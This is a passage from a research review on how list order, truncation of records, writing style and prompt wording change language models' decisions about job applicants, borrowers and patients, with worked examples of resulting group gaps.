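Other researchers have found the opposite preference, for the candidate listed first. In the September 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, the first of four applicants gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) had models choose between two people for outcomes that were good or bad for the person chosen. Rozado reports that most models tended to prefer the first person when the outcome was good.

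The quality of the candidates may explain part of the disagreement. The models in *Fragile Preferences* (2025) favoured the first of two candidates when both were strong and the second when both were weak. With three candidates, they favoured the one in the middle. But quality alone can't account for the results of Roy and colleagues. Their models did best when the strongest résumé came last, whether the other résumés lacked required qualifications or the strongest had extra ones.

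The effect of order also depends on the model and the length of the list. In *Multi2* (2025), GPT-4o favoured the first summary when comparing summaries of documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the second. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which isn't about hiring, found that models' choices shifted towards the top of the list as the number of options grew, wherever the correct one was. An employer who tested a model on pairs of applicants might therefore see a different preference when giving it 50.

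Some apparent position effects come from labels. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that match candidates to jobs, with up to 15 candidates labelled A to O. One fine-tuned model did well when the right candidate came first, but the first candidate was always labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the letters, they found that the model's preference for "A" explained most of the effect. Replacing letters with applicant numbers could change the preference again.

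Like a change of template, a change of order probably matters most in close cases. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), models assigned texts to categories, and reordering the categories changed the answer more often when the model was uncertain. Most changes were among the few options the model already rated highest. If hiring works the same way, order will often decide which of two good applications is selected, but will rarely get a very weak one selected.

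*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used prompts in which a model should have chosen a particular candidate half the time. GPT-4 often chose that candidate either nearly every time or almost never, and the order of the candidates strongly affected which of the two happened.

An employer therefore can't solve the problem by giving every first-listed candidate a fixed bonus. The bonus might help with the models that Roy and colleagues tested, but it would increase the first candidate's existing advantage in Vohra and Ravikiran's set-up. Averaging results over several candidate orders doesn't require knowing in advance which position the model favors.

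### From list order to a gap between groups

A position effect doesn't favour any group if the order of the list is random. But employers' lists usually aren't in random order, and the order can be related to ethnicity, sex or age.

Take two equally qualified candidates, one from group A and one from group B, and ignore ties. Suppose the model chooses whoever comes second with probability ½ + b, and that the candidate from group B comes second with probability ½ + c. Then the candidate from group B wins with probability

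(½ + c)(½ + b) + (½ − c)(½ − b) = ½ + 2bc

and the gap between the two groups' chances is 4bc. If either b or c is zero, there is no gap. Here are the results for a model that chooses the second candidate 70% of the time, so that b is 0.2:

| How often group B comes second | Group A wins | Group B wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random order) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
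| 100% | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

If the employer switches to a model that favours the first candidate just as strongly, the gaps stay the same size but group B becomes the disadvantaged group. A software update could therefore reverse the discrimination even if nobody changes the instructions or the résumés.

The same logic applies to longer lists. Let sᵢ be the chance that the model selects an otherwise equal candidate in position i, and let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the shares of each group's members who stand in that position. The gap in selection rates is

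Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) sᵢ

added up over all positions. It is zero if both groups are spread over the list in the same way.

Sorting applicants by surname often spreads groups unevenly through the list. Many common Chinese surnames, such as Wang, Xu, Yang and Zhang, start with letters near the end of the alphabet, so Chinese applicants tend to appear late. If the software has already sorted the résumés, removing the names before the model sees them doesn't change the order.

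Sorting by date of application could have a similar effect. People who hear about a vacancy from a friend at the company may apply sooner than those who find it on a job site, and if the company's staff are mostly from one group, their friends may be too. Sorting by application number usually gives the same order, since the numbers usually follow the date.

Some systems may instead sort applicants by a score from an earlier stage, so any bias in that score also affects the order. A model that favours candidates at the top of the list would add to that bias, while one that favours those at the bottom would partly offset it but also disadvantage candidates who earned their high scores.

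None of the hiring studies discussed here measured a group gap caused by alphabetical or date order, and several were designed so that no such gap could arise. Vohra and Ravikiran put each race in each position equally often. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit of 18 models, ran every comparison of two résumés twice, swapping their positions, and averaged the results. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the personal details under test, but it makes c zero. A system could therefore pass such an audit and still disadvantage a group in use if the employer's software always lists applicants by surname.

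The gap that list order could create between groups varies a lot. If one group always came first in a set-up like Vohra and Ravikiran's, it would gain only about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. The same order could do much more harm with the models that Roy and colleagues tested. The hiring tools from Lever, PageUp and Greenhouse seem to compare each candidate with the job's requirements, not with the other candidates. If so, list order shouldn't affect the model's assessment. Order could still affect the choice when a recruiter pastes ten résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best one.

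## What happens when a record is cut to fit?

Truncation differs from other format choices because it removes facts. If a bank converts an applicant's file from JSON to sentences and her result changes, the model has treated the same facts inconsistently. But if the bank's software drops half of her file, the result may change because the model has less information, even if it judges both versions sensibly. A more consistent model wouldn't fix this, because it still wouldn't receive the missing facts.

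### Common rules for cutting

To make a record fit, many systems drop the oldest entries. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of giving a patient's history to a model that answers questions about it. The simplest method sorts the record by date and removes the oldest entries until the rest fit.

A tail cut discards all text after the length limit. If the software cuts the whole prompt this way, it can remove even the question, which usually comes last.

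A system can also keep sections in a fixed order of priority. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, used language models to predict diagnoses from hospital records, with a limit of 3,000 characters. If a record was too long, their software considered the patient's main complaint first, then the history of the illness, the physical examination, the medications and so on. It kept each section whole if there was room for it. (If it recognized none of the sections, it fell back on a tail cut.)

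But the priority list omits two sections that the software had extracted, the course of the hospital stay and the pertinent test results. As described, the rule keeps these sections only if the patient's whole text fits, so a text slightly over the limit loses both. The rule also drops any section too long for the remaining space, so a detailed account of an illness can be dropped where a brief one would have been kept.

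The last common rule shrinks every section in proportion. In Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *CliBench*, an early test of clinical decisions, the software kept the instructions, the question, the patient's profile and past diagnoses in full. It then cut the end off each remaining section so that the share it kept was

(limit − protected text − space for the answer) / length of the remaining sections

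This leaves something from every section, but always loses what comes last in each one.

### Two applicants with the same payments

Anna and Ruth are two invented loan applicants. Each had 24 monthly payments due on an earlier loan, and missed four in the first year and none in the second. The record of each payment takes up 40 tokens, and the application form takes up 300. Ruth has moved house and changed jobs often, so her file also has 720 tokens of old addresses and employers, which come before the payments. If the limit for a file is 1,500 tokens, Anna's fits at 1,260 tokens, but Ruth's is 1,980 tokens, which is 480 too many.

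| Rule | Ruth's payments that reach the model | Share missed | What the model never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tail | First 12 | 33% | Her whole year without a missed payment |
| Shrink in proportion (form protected) | First 17 | 24% | Her last seven payments and some old employers |
| Drop the oldest entries | All 24 | 17% | Some old addresses |
| Fixed priority (form, payments, then the rest) | All 24 | 17% | All old addresses and employers |

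The model's input for Anna always contains 24 payments, 17% of them missed. Under the tail cut, its input for Ruth shows a third of her payments missed and no sign that she recovered.

Dropping the oldest entries works well for Ruth, but it would harm a borrower who paid on time for ten years and then missed a few payments after losing a job. The order of the file also matters, because the tail cut would remove the oldest payments instead if the bank listed the newest first.

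The template also affects how much of a record fits. If each payment took 60 tokens in JSON and 40 in a plain list, 1,200 tokens would hold 20 payments in JSON and 30 in the list. A bank that switched to a wordier template could therefore cut more facts from the model's input, even if its truncation rule stayed the same.

### How often do cuts happen?

Haghifam and colleagues counted how often their drop-oldest rule shortened the record in one test set of 400 questions about 20 real hospital patients. A cap of 110,000 tokens shortened it for 179 questions (44.8%), and the median loss among those questions was 35.1% of the record. A cap of 280,000 tokens, which they used with a larger model, shortened it for 21 questions (5.2%).

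Each patient has 20 questions, so the first figure corresponds to the records of about nine patients and the second to one or two, which makes both rough estimates. They also conflict with the study's list of record lengths, where the longest of these records has 211,000 tokens and should have fitted under the larger cap. The researchers probably counted tokens differently in the two places.

The amount of cutting depends heavily on the limit and the records. In two of the study's other test sets, every record fitted. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), which asked questions about health records, the software shortened about 95% of inputs. In *CliBench*, Llama 2 models accepted up to 4,096 tokens and received a median of 49% of the prompt, and only 2.5% for one patient. Mistral models, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, received 98.6% on average, but the worst-affected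 prompt lost three quarters of its text.

Some current models accept a million tokens, so the technical limit matters less than it did. But developers still set their own lower limits. Liu and colleagues set theirs at 3,000 characters to match what an older system in their comparison could use.

Records vary so much in length that an average can hide large losses. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes 26,948 American patients whose notes averaged 37,110 tokens and ranged from 824 to 417,776. A cap of 110,000 tokens would leave a record of average length whole but remove 74% of the longest. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of 100 people with a blood cancer, a third had records of up to 127,000 characters and a tenth had more than 541,000.

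### What happens to the answers?

The evidence on accuracy comes from studies of medical question answering and clinical prediction. No model in these studies allocated loans, jobs or treatment among people, so the results can't show how often cutting a record would lead to someone being denied a loan.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer care. Two models specialized in Finnish accepted only 8,192 tokens, and many records were longer. The larger model's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the shortest quarter of records to 6.2% on the longest, and the smaller model's fell from 74.5% to 0.9%. Several models that could fit every record declined only slightly, such as Llama-3.1-70B, which went from 96.4% to 93.8%. But a small DeepSeek model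 that could also fit every record fell from 61.3% to 40.6%.

Differences in patients and questions between these quarters can't plausibly explain a drop of 86 points, because several other models handled the longest records well. Missing facts probably don't explain all of it either. A simple program that searched the records for the answer words got 45% right overall, so a model scoring 6% has most likely stopped working properly. The paper doesn't describe any rule for cutting the long records, so the result is better evidence that exceeding a limit is dangerous than that a well-designed cut does harm.

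Haghifam and colleagues provide better evidence about losing older facts. Their system separates current facts from those that later entries have replaced or resolved. On the 400 hospital questions, GPT-5 scored 85.3 with both kinds and 53.5 with current facts only, on a measure of how many words the answer shares with the correct one. Leaving out the older facts lowered the score by 5 points on another test set and made little difference on the remaining two. A rule that drops old entries may therefore do little harm on some kinds of questions and a lot on others.

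In some tasks, a shorter history makes no measurable difference on average. Montgomery, Igel and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?*, predicted cancer and stroke from Danish hospital records, with a limit of 1,024 tokens and priority for recent events. Some of their methods used two tokens for each test result and others used one, so the one-token methods could fit more history. When they shortened the history for a one-token method to match the two-token methods, its predictions were not significantly worse. However, their model uses medical codes instead of ordinary text, and predictions for individual patients can change even when the average does not.

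### Long records that fit

A record can also be too long to use well even when it fits. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, gave 17 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about the care of 976 pregnant patients at a Chinese hospital. They asked each question three times, with only the relevant facts, with all records from that day, and with the full history up to that point, which averaged about 31,000 tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

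| Model | Relevant facts | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4 | 52.7 | 59.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

Every model scored 8 to 23 points lower with the full history than with the relevant facts alone. The full history contained those facts, so the models must have failed to find them or to treat them as important. Uneven attention to different parts of a text may contribute.

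Keeping only same-day records is an extreme version of dropping the oldest entries. Of the 17 models, 14 were less accurate with same-day records than with the full history, but MedGemma improved by almost 7 points. Cutting a record can therefore improve average accuracy for a model that handles long text poorly.

Accuracy with the full history also fell as the histories got longer. This is weaker evidence that length itself is the problem, because patients with long histories may have more complicated pregnancies. The comparison between the three versions avoids this problem because it used the same cases for each version.

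Xiang and colleagues also tested more careful ways of choosing the text. With three Qwen models, selecting the passages most relevant to the question shortened the average input from about 31,000 tokens to 4,300, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.6% to 58.9%. Giving extra weight to recent passages lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on questions that required facts from across the pregnancy, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Letting the model search the record step by step gave the highest accuracy, 64.2%, but used slightly more tokens than giving it the whole record.

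Another option is to remove repetition before removing facts. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) tested a method that shortened notes by 12% to 31% in four groups of patients. In the two groups where clinicians had supplied correct answers, models extracted information about as accurately from the shortened notes as from the originals. This could prevent some cuts but not all, because at least half of the affected questions in Haghifam and colleagues' study involved records that needed to shrink by at least 35% to fit.

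### Whose records lose the most?

Truncation could create a gap between groups if one group tends to have longer records. Older people and people with chronic illnesses have usually had more appointments, and people who often move may have more entries in a credit file. Recent migrants, however, may have local files too short to be cut.

A record's language could also affect how much of it fits. The Finnish records ranged from 408 to 5,508 words and from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. If the shortest and longest records are the same by both counts, they have 3.5 to 4.9 tokens per word, while ordinary English text usually has fewer than two. At those rates, a limit of 8,192 tokens would hold about 1,700 to 2,350 words, and half of the patients had records of 1,792 words or more. Comparing tokens per word exaggerates the disadvantage for Finnish, because Finnish often expresses in one word what takes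 several in English. It would be fairer to compare token counts for translations of the same record.

None of the studies discussed here links truncation to differences in decisions between groups. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* lists record lengths, ages and ethnicities in separate tables, so readers can't tell which groups have the longest records. The myeloma study breaks down accuracy by age and sex, and sorts patients by record length in a separate analysis.

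The size of such a gap would depend on two things. Let t be the share of a group whose records the software cuts, and d the average fall in those people's chance of approval as a result. The cuts then lower the group's approval rate by t × d, and the gap between younger and older applicants changes by

t(older) × d(older) − t(younger) × d(younger)

If the software shortens the files of 30% of older applicants and 10% of younger applicants, and each cut lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 10 percentage points, then approval rates fall by 3 points for older applicants and 1 point for younger ones, which changes the gap between them by 2 points. Equal cutting rates don't guarantee equal treatment, since the rule for cutting might remove more important facts from one group's files.

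An experiment could measure both quantities. Researchers would need records that fit in full within a large model's input limit and have a known outcome, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days. They would run each complete record twice to measure the noise floor, then apply each of the four cutting rules at several limits and compare the decisions for each person with and without the cut. They could also replace the cut text with irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of a shorter prompt, which can itself change accuracy.

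With 2,000 people in each group and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about 1 percentage point, so the experiment could detect a change of about 2 points. To test the effect of language, the researchers could translate the same records and apply the same token limit to each version.

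## Do the style and layout of a person's own documents change the decision?

People choose the tone, length and layout of a résumé or a message to a doctor, perhaps with help from a friend or a chatbot. Software can then change the document. For instance, a program that extracts text from a two-column PDF may lose the line breaks or mix up the columns.

### One candidate, five résumés

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested how much this matters in hiring. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations. Each occupation had two qualified candidates, two borderline ones and two underqualified ones. They then presented each candidate's facts in five styles:

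- bullet points (the original)
- the same facts with repetitive summary text added
- paragraphs
- smoother prose of the kind an AI writing assistant produces
- text with the damage that document extraction causes, including some lines out of order

An automatic check rejected five of the 510 résumés because they no longer contained the same evidence. Six small open models scored the rest one at a time against the job's requirements, so the order of candidates couldn't affect the result. The researchers then compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same occupation and checked whether the outcome changed when both résumés switched from the original style to another.

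| Model | Stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons that changed with style | Upper limit on full reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% | 18.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% | 13.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% | 11.9% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's other figures, as explained below.

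Chen and Xiao reported changes by style only for Qwen2.5-7B. Extraction damage changed 47.2% of its comparisons, AI-style prose 40.4%, paragraphs 38.0% and repetitive text 25.2%. They treat these figures as an illustration because Qwen was not clearly better than simple keyword matching at finding the stronger candidate.

The employer's formatting also mattered. Chat models are designed to receive each message inside a fixed pattern of markers, and three of the six models did much better with that pattern than with plain text. Llama-3.1-8B gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78.1% of cases with the pattern and 62.2% without it, and the share of comparisons that changed with style fell from 35.7% to 29.6%. For Gemma-2-2B, that share rose from 36.3% to 45.6% with the pattern, even though the model also gave the stronger candidate a higher score more often.

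### How many of the changes are reversals?

Chen and Xiao write that Llama-3.1-8B "reverses" 29.6% of decisions, but that figure also includes changes to or from a tie. A pair whose scores go from 80–80 to 81–80 counts as much as one in which the winner becomes the loser. In about a fifth of the pairs, the candidates are equally qualified, so a tie is the right answer and a one-point difference is enough to register as a change.

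With plain-text prompts, Gemma-2-2B gave the stronger candidate a higher score in only 28.7% of cases. A model that guessed and never gave both candidates the same score would do so in about 50%, so ties must have been common.

The paper also reports Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, and this makes it possible to limit the number of true reversals. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. However τ treats ties, it can't exceed (C − D) / (C + D), so

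D / (C + D) ≤ (1 − τ) / 2

For Llama-3.1-8B, τ averaged 0.755, so at most about 12% of pairs switched order. If τ covers the same pairs as the 29.6%, more than half of the changes were moves into or out of a tie. The same is true of the other five models. These changes can still matter to an applicant, because an employer with one interview slot has to break a tie. But 12% is a much better guide than 29.6% to how often style reversed which of two applicants ranked higher.

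In another respect, the study probably understates the problem, because both résumés in a comparison always had the same style. If AI-style prose added five points to every résumé's score, no comparison would change and the study would find no effect. Real applicants compete against people whose résumés differ in style, so five points could decide who gets the interview.

Chen and Xiao don't report scoring identical résumés twice, so it's unknown how much the results vary without any edits. The results of two keyword-matching methods changed in only 4% and 5% of comparisons, which suggests that the edits left most of the relevant phrases in place. The language models tested have eight billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models tend to be less sensitive to format, so the study's percentages aren't reliable estimates for current commercial hiring tools.

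### Losing the line breaks

An employer with hundreds of applicants might not have a language model read every résumé. Drawing on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a cheaper first step. A program converts each résumé and the job advertisement into embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning, and passes only the résumés most similar to the advertisement to the next stage.

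The researchers tested four commercial embedding models on 525 synthetic résumés and 1,175 from a public dataset. They took the résumés that ranked in the top 5, 10 or 100 for a job, edited them, and counted how many dropped out of that group. One edit replaced every line break with a space. Another added typing errors by replacing ten characters with ones from neighbouring keys.

The most extreme result was for mistral-embed, where removing the line breaks pushed 72.76% of the top five synthetic résumés out of the top five. Averaged over all four models and all three list lengths, it pushed out 28% of the top synthetic résumés and 15% of the top public ones, which had less formatting to lose. Typing errors had a smaller effect on most of the models.

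By the study's formula, each edited résumé competed against unedited ones. The results therefore capture the disadvantage to an applicant whose file the software converted badly, which Chen and Xiao's design leaves out. But they don't show how much the employer lost. Many of the synthetic résumés were for similar technology jobs, so the sixth-best match may have been nearly as suitable as the fifth.

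Seshadri and colleagues also changed applicants' names. Switching to a name typical of another gender or race removed about 32% of the synthetic résumés from the list on average. Switching to another name from the same group had a very similar effect, so most of that 32% can't be evidence of discrimination.

The effect still depended on the direction of the change. With mistral-embed, replacing a man's name with a woman's removed 63% of the top five, while the reverse removed 28%. A model can therefore be unstable in general and also favour one group.

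### Does a longer résumé help?

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested whether résumé length predicted success with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When models chose between two candidates, the correlation between length and winning averaged −0.020 and ranged from −0.198 to 0.118 across models. When they scored résumés one at a time, the average correlation was −0.109, so longer résumés scored slightly lower, but length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

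This is good evidence that length didn't cause the ethnic differences the study found, but weaker evidence that length never matters. The versions of a résumé for the same job differed only in a short section on languages, activities and hobbies, so the study never compared a one-page résumé with a four-page one. A low correlation, like a steady average, can also hide changes to individual results, such as the quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's comparisons that changed with repetitive text.

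### How patients write

Hospitals and clinics around the world already use language models to sort patients' messages by urgency, according to MIT News. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine edits to each of about 200 cases. Some cases came from a set of synthetic cancer patients with questions for their doctors, and others came from a medical forum on Reddit. Some edits changed the tone, others changed only the typing, and two changed or removed the patient's gender in cases where it shouldn't affect the treatment.

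Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, answered the messages. A small Llama model then labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral.

The researchers ran the original messages more than once and subtracted the changes that occurred between runs of the same message. The table gives the remaining effect on advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

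| Edit | Advice changed | Newly told to manage at home | Newly told to manage at home, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

(The last column covers only the cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, which is why it can exceed the one before it.)

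The direction of the changes matters more than their total number. Writing in lowercase changed the advice about as often as adding extra spaces, but it more often moved patients towards staying at home. Extra spaces raised the total number of changes in advice about whether to see a clinician by only 0.9 points, but raised changes towards not going by 4.0 points. If both figures have the same denominator, changes towards going must have fallen by about 3 points.

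Gourabathina and colleagues also found that the models did worse for women. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. After most of the edits, the models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women not to go. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

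These gender gaps are less certain than the overall effects because clinicians' answers were available for only about 140 cases. If half of those patients were women and the error rate was around 10%, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 percentage points for a single run of one model, and somewhat less for the average of several runs and models.

In a separate test with 1,333 cases, models diagnosed patients from written cases or simulated conversations. Every edit lowered accuracy, by 5 to 9 points. The similar effects are odd because the edits were as different as capital letters, typing errors and a change of gender. The edits may all affect the models equally, but a difference in how the software handled edited and unedited cases could also explain the similarity.

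### Do clinicians react in the same way?

If doctors also change their decisions when a patient sounds more worried, a model that does the same may only be imitating reasonable practice. Two studies from the same research group compared models with people.

For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 36 medical students and four models on 800 texts. Each text was an original case or an edited version of one, and three students read it. The researchers conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models' answers more than the students'.

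Their evidence for this is weak because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the edited ones. The researchers treat a high value as a sign of stability, but the value is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model recommends managing at home in 2% of cases, and its answers never change when the cases are edited. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits, the highest possible at that rate. A group of students who recommend it in 40% of cases and change a fifth of their answers gets 0.26 bits, so the students look more stable than the model. The models in this study did recommend managing at home very rarely, so the problem applies to them.

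MedPerturb's other result is more convincing. The study used GPT-4 to turn 100 written cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then to summarize what the patient said. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. No student read two versions of the same case, so some individual differences came from ordinary disagreement, but this can't easily explain a large shift in one direction. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. A hospital that relies on staff to catch a model's mistakes could therefore make their judgment worse by giving them an AI-written summary instead of the patient's own words.

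Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, made a stronger comparison, with ten qualified physicians and five models. The edits were also subtler. In one, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". Three physicians judged each original case, and their majority answer counted as correct for every version of it. These are the average accuracies on 165 posts from Reddit:

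| | Original | Dramatic language | Uncertain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

Physicians' accuracy fell by 5 points when the language was more dramatic. GPT-4o's fell by 10, or by 10.11 with the cancer cases included, but Llama and MedGemma lost only about as much as the physicians. Some models are therefore clearly more sensitive to tone than doctors, but not all are.

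The measured drop in the physicians' accuracy is probably a little too large, because their answers to the original posts helped define the correct answer. This raised their accuracy on those posts but not on the edited ones. Correcting for this would make GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek look worse by comparison. DeepSeek lost more than 12 points under every kind of edit, including removing the patient's gender, so its drop may have little to do with tone.

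To check whether the edits had changed the medical content, the researchers looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four types of edit, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Llama lost 3.5, Qwen lost 13.0, DeepSeek lost 14.2 and MedGemma lost 1.3. The physicians' stability on these cases is weak evidence, because the researchers selected the cases for it. The models' losses are better evidence, although a rewrite could alter a patient's situation without changing the answer to a yes/no question.

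In one case, a cancer patient had found it painful and difficult to swallow for a week and asked, "Is this a side effect of my treatment". The edited message added "likely" to the question and "some" before "difficulty swallowing". Physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions. Four of the five models stopped recommending a visit, test or referral after the edit.

The earlier study mostly found that edits reduced care, but models in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and edits often made this worse. The newer study also didn't find a consistent disadvantage for women. When it swapped patients' genders, most differences between originally female and originally male patients were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate about whether to recommend a visit for the originally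 female patients, both before and after the swap. These figures don't show whether a change of tone harms women more than men.

### From writing style to a gap between groups

A model that rewards polished writing favors a group whose documents are more often polished. In a hypothetical example, an employer's model gives résumés normally distributed scores with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, and professional polish adds 2 points. The two groups are equally qualified, but 70% of applicants in group A have polished résumés, compared with 40% in group B.

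| | Shortlisted with a cutoff of 70 | Shortlisted with a cutoff of 81.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpolished résumé | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Polished résumé | 38.2% | 7.4% |
| Group A overall | 36.0% | 6.6% |
| Group B overall | 33.8% | 5.9% |

Group B's rate is 94% of group A's with the lower cutoff and 89% with the higher one, even though the gap in percentage points is smaller with the higher cutoff. A small advantage in style therefore has a larger relative effect when an employer is very selective.

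Layout can work the same way. If a university's careers office gives every student the same two-column template, and the employer's software converts it badly, all of those students have the same disadvantage. Applicants who fill in a web form avoid the problem.

A gap can also appear when both groups write the same way, if the formatting affects the model's decisions about one group more. *The Medium is the Message* reports a higher error rate for women after extra spaces were added, which would be an example if it holds up in larger samples.

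None of these studies measured how the styles they tested vary between real groups. *The Medium is the Message* used typing errors and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and it cites research in which people and programs associated uncertain and colourful language with women. But researchers or a language model created all the edits. To estimate the actual gap between groups, someone would have to collect documents from real applicants, measure how style varies between groups, and have a model choose between documents that state the same facts in those styles.

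AI writing tools could narrow or widen the gap. They let applicants who write imperfect English produce fluent prose, which removes a disadvantage if everyone uses them. If mainly younger or better-paid applicants use them, the same preference for polished writing would favour those applicants instead.

### When style is relevant

Style is sometimes relevant to the decision. An employer hiring an editor has good reason to consider typing errors, and a clear, well-organized résumé is some evidence that a person can write clear reports. In medicine, the way a patient describes a symptom can suggest how severe it is. The physicians' changes in *Sense and Sensitivity* are consistent with this, so it would be wrong to count every response to tone as a mistake.

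This argument explains only some of the effects, though. It doesn't apply to line breaks that a PDF converter removed, because the applicant didn't remove them. It also can't explain most of Chen and Xiao's results, in which both candidates always had the same style. If polish is evidence of writing ability, two equally polished candidates should both benefit, and their ranking should stay the same. And now that a chatbot can polish anyone's résumé, polish is weaker evidence about the person than it used to be.

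An employer who thinks style is relevant can test this by checking whether it affects decisions more for jobs that involve writing. *Small Changes, Big Impact* made a similar check on hobbies and activities. A robotics club might suggest technical interest as well as gender or ethnicity, so the researchers compared male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral jobs. Résumés with Chinese-associated details did best in all three categories, and the gap between ethnic groups was largest in the neutral jobs. When only the stated languages differed, the Chinese-associated version still won most often with all four models tested, even though the researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language. The languages could still be relevant, because a Singaporean employer might value Mandarin without requiring it. But an employer who values Mandarin or good writing can list it as a criterion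 and score it separately, which is fairer than letting it influence the whole assessment.

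## Does rewording or restructuring the question change which groups are favoured?

An employer can ask a model to shortlist or reject each applicant, score applicants from 1 to 5, or rank four of them, and can phrase any of these requests formally or casually. If a model favours women under one phrasing and men under another, an auditor's conclusion about discrimination will depend on which phrasing the auditor tested.

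### Early tests

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had a language model write 96 yes/no questions about decisions such as loans, job offers and visas, checked them by hand and kept 70. In these, a yes was always good for the person. By changing only the person's age, gender and race, they produced 9,450 prompts. Their discrimination score compares each group with a 60-year-old white man:

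score = ln[p / (1 − p)] for the group − ln[p / (1 − p)] for the white man

where p is the model's probability of a yes. A score of +1 would raise the chance of a yes from 50% to 73%. Women, non-binary people and non-white people had positive scores, and people over 60 had negative ones.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the questions in six styles:

- in the first person
- as a formal bulleted list
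- as a list of pros and cons
- with emotional phrases, such as "This choice is incredibly important"
- with typing errors, missing words and no capitals
- with coded hints, such as "looking for a clean-cut all-American type"

The direction of the differences stayed roughly the same in all six, but their size changed. Emotional phrasing made them larger and formal bullet points made them smaller. The score varied about as much between styles as between the instructions that the researchers tried as remedies, such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal. (The coded hints aren't a pure change of format, since they suggest that the user wants to discriminate.)

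The gap in approval rates can also change while a group's score stays the same. Suppose the score is 0.5. If the white man has a 50% chance of a yes, the group's chance is 62%, a gap of 12 points. If another style makes the model more lenient and raises the white man's chance to 95%, the group's chance is 97%, a gap of 2 points.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, changing the names and pronouns to signal a different race and gender in each version, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. Most models gave women and non-white applicants moderately higher ratings.

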